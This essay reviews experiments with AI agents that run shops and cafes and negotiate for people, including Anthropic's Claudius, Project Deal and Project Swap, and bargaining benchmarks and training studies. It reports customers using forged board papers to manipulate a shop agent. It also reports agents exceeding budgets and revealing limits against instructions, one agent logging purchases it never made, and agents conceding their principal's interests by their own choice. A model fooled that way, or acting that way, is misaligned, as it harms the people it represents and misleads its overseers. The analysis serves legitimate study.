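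Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals and rules as the conversations filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's Logan Graham added that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions of Claude the company releases. The memory explanation is plausible, but long conversations also give people more chances to persuade the model, so the two effects are hard to separate. Showing the same forged minutes to a freshly started copy would help distinguish them.

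### What a person would have done

Anthropic judged that Claudius did worse than one would expect of a human manager, but no person ran the shop for comparison. The lack of a comparison hardly matters for some of the mistakes, because no competent shopkeeper would sell a car for $1 or let a customer pay for store credit with the same store credit. The forged board papers are a less clear case, because they might have fooled an employee in their first week.

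The customers were also unusual. Andon Labs says that on most days people tried several times to trick the agent at each of its machines, and acknowledges that this may have made the tests less realistic. Willison writes in *Project Vend* that as soon as he read about the set-up, he wondered whether Anthropic's staff could resist tricking the machine. An ordinary customer has little reason to spend hours arguing for free snacks, and a human shopkeeper could walk away or ask a colleague whether a board meeting that a customer described had really happened. In the first phase, Claudius could also check with others, because its instructions allowed it to ask Andon Labs questions for free.

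It was also unclear whom Claudius should obey. Its customers worked for the company that hosted the shop, and in the first phase that company was also running the experiment. In the instructions it published, Anthropic made profit the goal but did not say who could change that goal. An agent in that position is not foolish to give some weight to employees' wishes, but it still needs to know who has the final say.

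Anthropic describes the mistakes in detail but does not count the ordinary requests that went smoothly, so Claudius's failure rate is unknown. A fair test would have a person run the shop in some weeks, using the same Slack account, tools and notes, without telling customers which weeks.

### Shops and a café in 2026

A year after the office shop opened, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said that it had been doing so well after six months that it became a bit boring, and that he doubted people could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He gave no figures, and his company runs the shop.

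About 25 Fortune journalists tried to break a later agent, Vendo, by having it buy supplies for a conference. It refused to buy firearms or marijuana. It also rejected a letter that one editor had forged on hotel notepaper, which named senior staff and presented the request as official. Claudius had done worse against forged papers about half a year earlier, though a single letter is a much weaker attack than Long's. Vendo struggled with the number of requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, so the goods barely arrived in time.

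Meanwhile, Andon Labs had opened a full shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000 and an instruction to make a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April 2026 that Luna forecast that the shop would be profitable within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that the shop was still unprofitable in August.

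Luna's prices were high. The Shop! Association, a retail trade group, reports, citing the New York Times, that Luna charged $28 for a mug, $14 for a handful of pistachios and $10 for a bar of soap. The shop has no price tags because the founders wanted customers to pick up a phone and ask Luna.

Luna was much more lenient with its staff. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna responded with warnings and extra training. It had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. Andon Labs finally told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. As in the Happy Hour, the agent made a sensible decision once someone asked the right question, but here forgetting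 explains more of the delay.

In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, has managed a café since mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. It arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within about a month Mona had spent over $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of goods. Some of the spending was normal for opening a café, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs attributes these mistakes to Mona's limited context window, because Mona no longer has access to old orders once they drop out of it.

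Nobody talked Mona into any of this, so its losses have little to do with conceding too much. Cafés run by people often lose money at first too. However, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

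## Markets in which agents trade on people's behalf

In the shops and the café, an agent dealt with people. When the buyer and the seller each send an agent, there is no customer to wear the agent down, but also no person watching for a bad deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a market of this kind, which the company ran for a week in December 2025 among staff in its San Francisco office.

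### How Project Deal worked

Sixty-nine employees volunteered, and Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind, and how their agent should behave. Their answers shaped each agent's instructions. Each person had $100 to spend and received whatever was left, plus any earnings, as a gift card.

The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel, using ordinary language and no fixed procedure. They could not consult the people they represented, who met afterwards to hand over the goods.

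Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people each time. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted, and participants didn't learn which until they had completed a survey. In that run, the agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

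This design makes the comparison between the models unusually good, because each person offered the same goods with the same instructions in every run, and the weaker model was assigned at random.

### What a better model was worth

The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

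| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The average price was $20.05, so a better model gained a seller about 13% of the price and saved a buyer about 12%. Two extra deals is also a large increase, since each person took part in only about five in the run that counted.

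To separate the model's effect from the item's, Anthropic fitted all 782 sales from the four runs to an equation of the form

$$\text{price} = a_i + c_r + 2.68\,S - 2.45\,B + \text{error},$$

where $a_i$ is the usual price of item $i$ and $c_r$ allows for differences between runs. $S$ is 1 if the seller had Opus and 0 if the seller had Haiku, and $B$ is the same for the buyer. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the expected price rises by only 23 cents. Most of the advantage on price therefore lasts only as long as the other side lacks it.

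Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in the estimate, which is that the agents chose whom to trade with, even though people were assigned models at random. If Opus was better at finding promising partners, the estimate overstates how well it haggled.

In one example, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. The buyer's agent in the $65 sale also ran on Opus, but it bargained poorly, announcing in its opening post that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked for around $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference. GPT-4 also tended to meet halfway in NegotiationArena two years earlier.

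### Whether people noticed

After the trading, participants saw their results from all four runs without knowing which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result, a split that could easily be due to chance. People rated the deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference was not significant.

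Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. With only 28 people, though, the rankings are consistent with anything from a mild preference for Haiku to three in four people preferring Opus. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence that the disadvantage is hard to see, but people can consider a price fair even when they could have got a better one. Someone selling a broken bike could reasonably consider both $38 and $65 fair. Outside an experiment, the seller would see only one of those prices and be even less likely to notice the disadvantage.

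People may also care about things the price doesn't measure. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Still, 46% of those asked said they would pay for a service like this, though people who volunteer for such a market at an AI company are probably keener than most.

Michelle Vaccaro, one of the researchers behind the prompt-writing competition described earlier, says capable agents could reduce inequality by providing professional negotiating skill to people who have no time to learn it and can't afford to hire anyone. They could also strengthen existing advantages if the people with the most resources have the strongest agents. Her comments appear in 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

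### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants asked for tough tactics. One told his agent to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify these participants, then compared their results with everyone else's.

Goods from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers' asking prices were about $26 higher on average, which accounted for nearly all of the difference. The remaining difference of about $1 was not statistically significant. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of selling an item or on the price that buyers paid.

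Anthropic doubts that the agents ignored their instructions, because some followed unusual ones very well. The agent that bought the bike spoke throughout as an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, as its owner had asked. This is weak evidence, because adopting a voice is much easier than holding out for a price, and an agent could sound tough and still accept a price halfway between the two offers.

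The comparison is also less reliable than the one between models, since people chose their own instructions. People who asked for aggressive bargaining may have had different goods or different expectations. Setting a high asking price is a way to bargain hard, so taking it out of the comparison may remove part of what the instruction was meant to achieve. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed.

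### Weaker agents and broken budgets

Both models in Project Deal came from the same company. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated consumer sales between nine models, all now old, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. The goods were real cars, electronic devices and properties. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller saw an estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price.

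The table shows average discounts from the retail price in 39 cases where every pairing reached a deal. DeepSeek-R1 is the strong agent, and the others are weak ones.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% |
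| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% |

A weak agent therefore cost a seller far more than it cost a buyer. In dollars, the seller represented by GPT-3.5 received 14% less on average than in the match between two strong agents. This is the drop in sale price, although the study describes it as a drop in earnings. The seller's costs stayed the same, so its profit must have fallen by a larger percentage. The average sale was about $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties probably dominate the dollar figures.

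In Project Deal, a better model helped buyers and sellers about equally. The simulated buyers may have had less influence because they knew the retail price but not the lowest price the seller could afford to accept.

The agents also broke explicit limits. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget as a buyer at a rate of 11.8% and sold below cost at a rate of 7.9%. GPT-3.5's rates were 6.3% and 5.8%. The other seven models exceeded their budgets at rates below 5% and sold below cost at rates of about 2% or less. GPT-4o extracted the prices and decided when the two sides had agreed, so some of the rarer violations could be its mistakes.

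Skill at bargaining did not guarantee that an agent stayed within its budget. o3 was the best bargainer overall but exceeded its budget at a rate of 2.7%, compared with 0.4% for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Most people would probably accept a slightly worse price from an agent that never exceeds their budget.

No model exceeded its budget when it had enough to pay the full retail price, but some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price, even though they knew what it was. Often, the seller asked about the budget early on and the buyer revealed it, despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary. The seller then raised its price towards that figure, and the buyer agreed. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek models never overpaid like this. In Liu's later tests of faithful representation, nearly every model showed the same habit of revealing limits.

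Zhu, Sun and colleagues also report that buyers with larger budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts. The average discounts at the largest and smallest budgets differed by almost 9 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the budget limits themselves, because a buyer who can spend only 80% of the wholesale cost has to get a deep discount or leave without a deal, however well it bargains. The purchases above the retail price are better evidence that a large budget made the agents careless, because a sensible buyer would have refused them at any budget.

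### Taking the first offer

Shoppers also have to choose a seller, and a rival's offer is often their best argument for a lower price. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that Microsoft researchers built to study this choice. In its larger version, 100 agents shopped on customers' behalf among 300 fictional restaurants and contractors, each with its own agent.

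Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating or live music. The customer's agent could search, message businesses, receive proposals and pay. The gain to customer $i$ from purchase $j$ was

$$U_{ij} = V_i F_{ij} - P_j,$$

where $P_j$ is the price and $V_i$ is twice the average price of the items. $F_{ij}$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose a dish costs $11 on average, so the customer values a suitable meal at $22. A restaurant that charges $10 and has everything the customer asked for leaves a gain of $12. A cheaper one that charges $8 but has no live music leaves a loss of $8. An agent that buys without asking about the music can therefore do worse than one that buys nothing.

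When a perfect search gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total gain for customers. The leading models of 2025 did worse with an ordinary search, where the agents wrote their own queries and paged through the results. They still beat a shopper who always picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without asking about anything else, which shows that the agents could gather information by talking to each other.

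They were much worse at comparing offers. All the models were biased towards the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. The agents had been told to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price, and they could have waited for a second offer, since the formula has no penalty for waiting. This looks like a knowing-doing gap, although Bansal and colleagues did not ask the models whether a buyer should compare offers.

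The bias helps explain why customers did worse with more choice. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result understates what it could do. If every business on a short list is suitable, taking the first offer costs the customer only the difference in price. On a long list, the first offer may come from a business that doesn't meet the customer's needs, in which case the customer loses the whole price.

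Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not get better results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that more conversations also fill the agent's context with irrelevant material and bring in more poor offers early on. They caution that the effect may come from their particular design and these agents' limits, and may not occur in every market of agents.

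### Trading books after a five-minute chat

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) is a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and made deals with one another. Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic used the rankings to score how well each agent had represented its user.

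After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would get half of them right. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a random order would agree with the person on 22 or 23 of them, and the agents agreed on about 27. If two rankings agree on a fraction $q$ of pairs, the standard rank correlation is

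$$\tau = 2q - 1,$$

where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. For the agents, it was only 0.22.

The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. Anthropic judges that they traded well with what they knew. In most of the bargaining games described earlier, the instructions gave the exact value of every term, so a poor result had to come from how the agent bargained. In this market, an agent could get the book it wanted even though its person would never read it. A longer interview would probably have helped these participants more than better bargaining.

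Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. Instructions may have mattered slightly more than in Project Deal, since 凤凰网 reports that agents told to be tough and ruthless had a small edge. All the agents in both projects were versions of Claude, so neither project tested them against another company's models or against an agent built to exploit them.

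### Conceding so that everyone gets a book

According to 凤凰网, some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books lower on their person's list so that every agent in the experiment could get a book.

These agents knew which book ranked higher and deliberately took another, so this isn't a knowing-doing gap. It fits the last of the four explanations set out at the start, that an agent may not treat the assigned goal as its own. Whether it was a failure depends on what the person wanted. Anthropic describes the event's aim as everyone taking home a summer read they would enjoy. An employee who joined on those terms might well be embarrassed to find their agent had left a colleague with nothing.

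Some people say they want their agent to concede. One participant in Project Deal explained that he would be trading with coworkers, so it was important that they think of him as nice and not as a haggler. An agent that got as much money as possible from them would have served him badly. Another participant let her agent spend up to $5 on a gift for itself, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls.

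An agent may guess from a friendly setting that the person it represents would want to be generous, and give away that person's money without permission. The same habit would be expensive in a dispute with an airline or a landlord. The other side can also exploit it easily by faking desperation, as NegotiationArena showed, because the agent usually can't check whether the need is real.

A stronger argument for conceding than politeness is that people can expect to do better when everyone's agent does it. Suppose ten people swap books, and their agents all bargain as hard as they can. Eight people get a book they value at 9 and two get nothing, so the average is 7.2. If all the agents instead give way whenever someone would be left out, everyone gets a book they value at 8. Nobody knows beforehand whether they would be one of the two who get nothing, so all ten have reason to prefer the second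 market. But once the other nine agents are committed to giving way, any one person can get a 9 by sending a hard bargainer. These numbers are invented, but the small advantage of the ruthless agents in Project Swap fits this pattern. A person whose agent is the only one to concede may lose out.

A test could distinguish this kind of generosity from weak bargaining by varying whether the other agent needs the concession. An agent that gives up a better book only when someone would otherwise get none is pursuing a goal of its own. If it also gives way to an agent that already has a good book but insists on a better one, it is yielding to pressure. The person it represents gets a worse book in both cases, but an instruction to put that person's interests first should fix only the generosity.

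### Norms for agents that negotiate

Anthropic is apparently working out where to draw this line. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had been asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests and still reach fair outcomes. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the report, describes the problem as how a machine can be loyal to its client without running over the other side. The information comes from unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment.

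According to 凤凰网, one of these people said that Anthropic is studying "negotiation norms" for models dealing with each other. The company is weighing how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side's agent. It wants agents to be sceptical without becoming paranoid. The uses under consideration extend well beyond second-hand books and include customer service disputes and pay negotiations.

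Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The document could specify in advance whether the agent may make concessions for fairness. It could also specify who may change the agent's goal, which was unclear in the company's staff shop. But it could not include everything the user wants, and the market in Project Swap fell short mainly because the agents lacked such information.

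## What changes the behaviour: instructions, scaffolding and training

A developer whose agent concedes too much can rewrite its instructions, give it better tools, let it reason for longer, or train it on negotiations. Researchers have suggested four causes for the problem, and each would need a different remedy, so the remedy that works is a clue to the cause.

| Suspected cause | What should help if it is right |
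|---|---|
| Training to be helpful and agreeable | Instructions to be tough, or training that rewards something other than pleasing people |
| Missing tools or memory | Notes, calculations and set procedures |
| Weak reasoning about the other side | More reasoning before each message |
| No training on the results of interactions | Training that rewards good deals |

If training that rewards good deals improves a model's negotiating, that would not prove the model had only lacked practice, because the training might also have weakened a habit of being agreeable.

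### Five models with the same advice

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (April 2026) is useful here because every model in its benchmark had the same tools and advice. It is very probably the analysis that Yale publicised in December 2026, since four of its five authors work at Yale and it covers 15,000 negotiations among five models.

The models haggled over 600 listings of consumer goods. Only 400 of them had a price that could suit both sides. The seller posted a price, and buyer and seller then took turns for up to ten rounds. Agents could look up past prices and made their offers through formal commands. Their instructions included textbook tactics, such as opening with an ambitious figure and making progressively smaller concessions. The instructions also told agents to work out what a deal was worth before accepting it. Each of the five models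 played both roles against every model, including itself.

The table covers the listings where a deal was possible. The last two columns count failed negotiations as zero.

| Model | Buyer's share per deal | Seller's share per deal | Buyer's share overall | Seller's share overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
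| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. With a cost of 40, that means asking roughly 122 instead of 79 to 86. It then conceded faster than any other seller and still kept most of the surplus. Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly as a buyer because it conceded quickly, and this didn't bring it more deals. It closed 86.4% of its purchases, compared with 98.0% for o3. Its share of the surplus was lowest on cheap goods, at 17%, and rose to 30% on the most expensive ones, while o3 got between 44% and 50% at every price level.

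All five models are old by the standards of late 2026. They had the same tools and instructions, so neither can explain the differences between them. Every seller had read the advice to open high, and o3 followed it much further than the rest. The study had no runs without the advice, so it can't show how much it helped.

### Is agreeableness to blame?

The study attributes weak bargaining to training that rewards fluency and agreeableness. This is a conjecture, because the study did not compare the same model before and after that training.

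Instructions to bargain aggressively had little effect in Project Deal. If conceding were a superficial habit, they should have removed it. The habit may be too deep for a prompt to change, or the model may not know how to follow the instructions.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had models buy goods from an ordinary seller and from one that pleaded for sympathy to get a better price. A buyer scored 1 for getting all of the surplus and 0 for paying its whole budget or failing to reach a deal. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort averaged 0.40 against the ordinary seller and 0.38 against the pleading one. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 0.32 to 0.28 and Kimi K2 from 0.34 to 0.29.

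Liu and colleagues call this artificial empathy, but the drops are small, and GPT-5.4's could be due to chance. Scores fell further when the seller insulted the buyer. GPT-5.4's fell to 0.13 in one of the paper's tables and 0.23 in another. Pity therefore explains very little of these models' poor prices. Agreeableness could also make them eager to close the deal, which would lower a buyer's score against every kind of seller.

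### Tools, memory and more reasoning

Better tools and procedures help some agents. In PieArena, a private planning step raised several models' joint gains, and Anthropic attributes much of its shop's improvement to a rule about checking costs before quoting a price. These fixes help agents that skip a calculation or lose track of a fact, but an agent that has all the facts can still choose badly.

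*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same group, tested a seller with one item and three possible buyers. The seller could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it had to decide whom to pursue. At every turn it received the full conversations, a summary of each buyer's bids and a count of the messages it had left.

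One buyer could afford roughly the list price, one about three quarters of it and one about half. All three opened with similarly low bids, so the seller couldn't infer their budgets from those bids. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort wrote to an average of 2.94 of the three buyers, but only 38% of its sales went to the buyer with the largest budget. Most of the other models also tended to settle for the middle buyer. Forgetting can't explain this, because the summary listed every bid.

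If the trouble is weak reasoning about the other side, letting a model reason for longer should help. It usually did, but only somewhat.

| Model and role | Without extended reasoning | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, buyer | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, buyer | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| gpt-oss-120b, buyer | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1, seller to three buyers | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Reasoning made GPT-5.1 search more widely but did not improve its choice of buyer. It contacted 2.94 buyers on average when it reasoned, compared with 1.74 when it did not, but picked the richest one slightly less often.

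### Letting a rule choose the price

If a model writes good messages but picks poor prices, a developer can have a separate component set the prices. He, Chen and colleagues (2018) tried this before today's language models existed, in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*. One component chose the next move, such as a counteroffer, and another put it into words. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) reports that this design led to more agreements and avoided the degenerate behaviour that came from training a whole system on rewards at once. Xia and colleagues (2024) used a similar design with a modern language model, with a fixed procedure calculating the offers.

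Nguyen and colleagues apply the idea to freight brokers, who hire trucking companies and want to pay them as little as possible. The broker's pricing software sets a minimum rate $r_{\min}$ and a target rate $r_{\text{target}}$. In round $t$ of $T$, the broker offers

$$\text{offer}(t) = r_{\min} + \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{1/\beta}\left(r_{\text{target}} - r_{\min}\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{3}{\text{spread}},$$

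where the spread is the gap between the two rates as a percentage of the minimum. A large $\beta$ makes the broker concede early, and a small one makes it hold out. Suppose the minimum is $1,800 and there are ten rounds. With a target of $1,818, the spread is 1% and $\beta$ is 3, so by round five the broker has already gone 79% of the way and offers $1,814. With a target of $1,980, the spread is 10% and $\beta$ is 0.3. The broker has then gone only 10% of the way by round five and offers $1,818. It haggles where there is money to save and otherwise books the truck.

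When fuel prices raise the target in the middle of a negotiation, the formula can lower the broker's next offer even though the market has gone up. For example, if the broker has offered $1,812 in round three and the target then jumps from $1,818 to $1,980, the formula makes the broker hold out and offer only $1,808 in round four. A trucking company would take that for bad faith. Nguyen and colleagues' system therefore finds the point on the new curve that matches or slightly exceeds the last offer and continues from there. In this example it offers $1,818, and the language model only turns that number into a message.

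In 3,375 simulated negotiations, this system and an unconstrained 20-billion-parameter model, gpt-oss-20b, reached similar agreement rates and savings. However, gpt-oss-20b is a weak baseline. It scored only 0.12 in Liu and colleagues' buying test, even with reasoning, against 0.40 for GPT-5.4. The loads were also invented, and the trucking companies in this comparison followed five fixed scripts. Two of the three authors work for a freight company.

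A pricing formula that never tries to persuade and hardly takes account of what the other side writes did as well as a model that was free to do both. The model's own choice of prices therefore added nothing in that setting. This means that small models are weak at choosing prices, since their wording was apparently good enough. The finding doesn't extend to strong models. In TERMS-Bench, a fixed rule beat GPT-4o-mini but lost to every leading model of 2026.

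A rule has an advantage even over strong models, because the other side's arguments can't change the price it sets. The model that writes the messages might still reveal the price limit, so a careful designer would keep it out of the model's instructions. The harder problem is writing the rule, which is easy for a single price but would be much more complicated for a job offer with eight terms.

### Learning from examples

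An agent can also learn from earlier negotiations without any change to the model. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) had models play against each other, with another model as a critic. The researchers used the critic's feedback to pick out strong negotiations, then added the transcripts to the prompt as examples for later games. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, this improved the prices the models got. The models must therefore already have been capable of better bargaining with the right prompt. This looks like a knowing-doing gap, although the examples may also have taught them something new.

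The bilateral-trade researchers also trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in two stages. They first had a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, negotiate with itself, then filtered the transcripts and trained the Qwen models to reproduce each turn from the conversation before it. In the second stage, the Qwen models negotiated against GPT-4.1 and learned from the results.

This second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The model attempted each negotiation eight times, and the training compared each attempt's reward $R$ with the average of the eight:

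$$\text{advantage} = \frac{R - \text{average } R}{\text{standard deviation of } R}.$$

Comparing attempts at the same negotiation matters because an easy one would otherwise make any tactic look good. The reward was

$$R = 0.5\,F + 0.5\,E + 0.5\,C + S.$$

$F$ is the share of messages with a readable command, $E$ is the share of those commands that ran, and $C$ is a check that the agent did not propose or accept terms worse than ones already rejected. $S$ is the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. The table shows some results before training, after imitation, and after both training stages. The o3-mini rows show results against an opponent that neither stage used.

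| Result | Opponent | Before | After imitation | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer, surplus share per deal | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer, surplus share per deal | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 14B seller, deal rate | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller, deal rate | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| 8B seller, sales at a loss when no deal was possible | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
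| 8B seller, sales at a loss when no deal was possible | o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Training the models to imitate examples made them bargain much more firmly. From the start, they had been advised to open high and concede slowly, but they did so only after this training. They also bargained more firmly against o3-mini, so they had not just learned GPT-4.1's weaknesses.

Firmness helped some models more than others. With failed negotiations counted as zero, the 8B buyer's share against GPT-4.1 rose from about 12% to 28%. Before imitation, the 14B seller earned about 38% on the same measure. Afterwards, it held out too long and failed to sell so often that it can't have earned more than about 34%, even if every sale had brought the best average share the study reports for any price range.

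### Why one reward failed and another worked

Reinforcement learning then undid most of the change, and the models went back to closing deals on poor terms. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which gave an agent zero for surplus whether it walked away from an impossible deal or sold at a loss, so it never learned to prefer walking away.

This explains the loss-making sales well, but it is less convincing about the lower shares. Liu and colleagues also gave nothing for walking away, and their buyer became far tougher. They trained Qwen3-30B, a somewhat larger open model, with no examples to imitate. For a purchase at price $P$, with the buyer's budget $B$ and the seller's cost $C$, the reward was

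$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}.$$

A buyer that offered more than its budget got −1, and the negotiation ended at once. The table shows the result on 128 products that the model had not seen in training.

| Buyer | Average reward | Deal rate | Surplus share per deal | Offers above budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 0.01 | 73.4% | 24% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 0.77 | 92.0% | 84% | 0.1% |
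| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 0.40 | 91.8% | 44% | 0.0% |

This comparison favours the trained buyer because it had practised against the same seller, another copy of Qwen3-30B. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.41. That was still more than double the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer, although the trained buyer closed fewer deals (75% compared with 91%).

The multi-buyer study trained a seller in much the same way. In the test with three buyers, its average reward was 0.58, against 0.12 for GPT-5.1, and 99.5% of its sales went to the richest buyer. A second test had five buyers who chose their own opening bids, which revealed more about their budgets. In that test the trained seller scored 0.54 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.40, so much of the original gap was specific to the first test.

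The course of that training suggests another reason why the bilateral-trade models fell back. In the first 12 steps, the seller learned to stop selling below cost. Over the next 18, it learned to close more deals, at prices barely above cost. It began to hold out for more and to find the richest buyer only after step 30. The bilateral-trade training may have stopped in a phase like the second, which would explain why its models closed nearly every deal but on poor terms. This is a guess, and the two projects also differed in their models, opponents and rewards. Training the bilateral-trade models for longer would test it.

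Outcome-based training produced the largest gains of all the remedies, as the fourth explanation predicts. But both successes came from haggling over a single price, where a program can calculate the reward exactly.

### Giving credit to single lines

Most social goals have no such number. In Sotopia, a judge gives one score to a whole conversation, so a good score doesn't show which of the ten or so lines led to it.

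*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to copy every line of good conversations. It first trained the model on GPT-4's conversations. It then had the model talk to itself and trained it on the conversations that GPT-4 rated highest for goal completion. Across all of Sotopia's scenarios, the average goal score rose from 5.07 to 7.27 after the first step and to 7.62 after the second, level with GPT-4. Training the model only on its own best conversations raised the score only to 5.83, so most of the improvement came from copying a stronger model.

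On the hard tasks, GPT-4 as judge rated the trained model almost level with GPT-4 as a player (5.71 against 5.89), but human raters found a wider gap (4.29 against 5.25). The model had learned partly to achieve its goals and partly to score well with the judge that selected its training data.

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, worked out how much each line had contributed. GPT-4o read a finished conversation and gave each line a contribution $a_t$ between 0 and 1. The line's reward was then

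$$r_t = G \times a_t,$$

where $G$ is the score for the whole conversation. If a buyer scored 8 for its goal, a line that won a discount might have a contribution of 0.9 and earn 7.2, while a greeting with 0.1 would earn 0.8. The researchers did the same for two other Sotopia scores, relationship and knowledge, put all three on the same scale and averaged them.

During live training, the outcome of a conversation is not yet known, so Yu and colleagues trained a second model to predict the reward for each line from the conversation so far. They then used its predictions to train the agent, Qwen2.5-7B. These are the goal scores on the hard tasks, as judged by GPT-4o.

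| Training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o only | 6.76 |
| Same reward for every line, goal only | 5.61 |
| Separate credit for each line, goal only | 7.21 |
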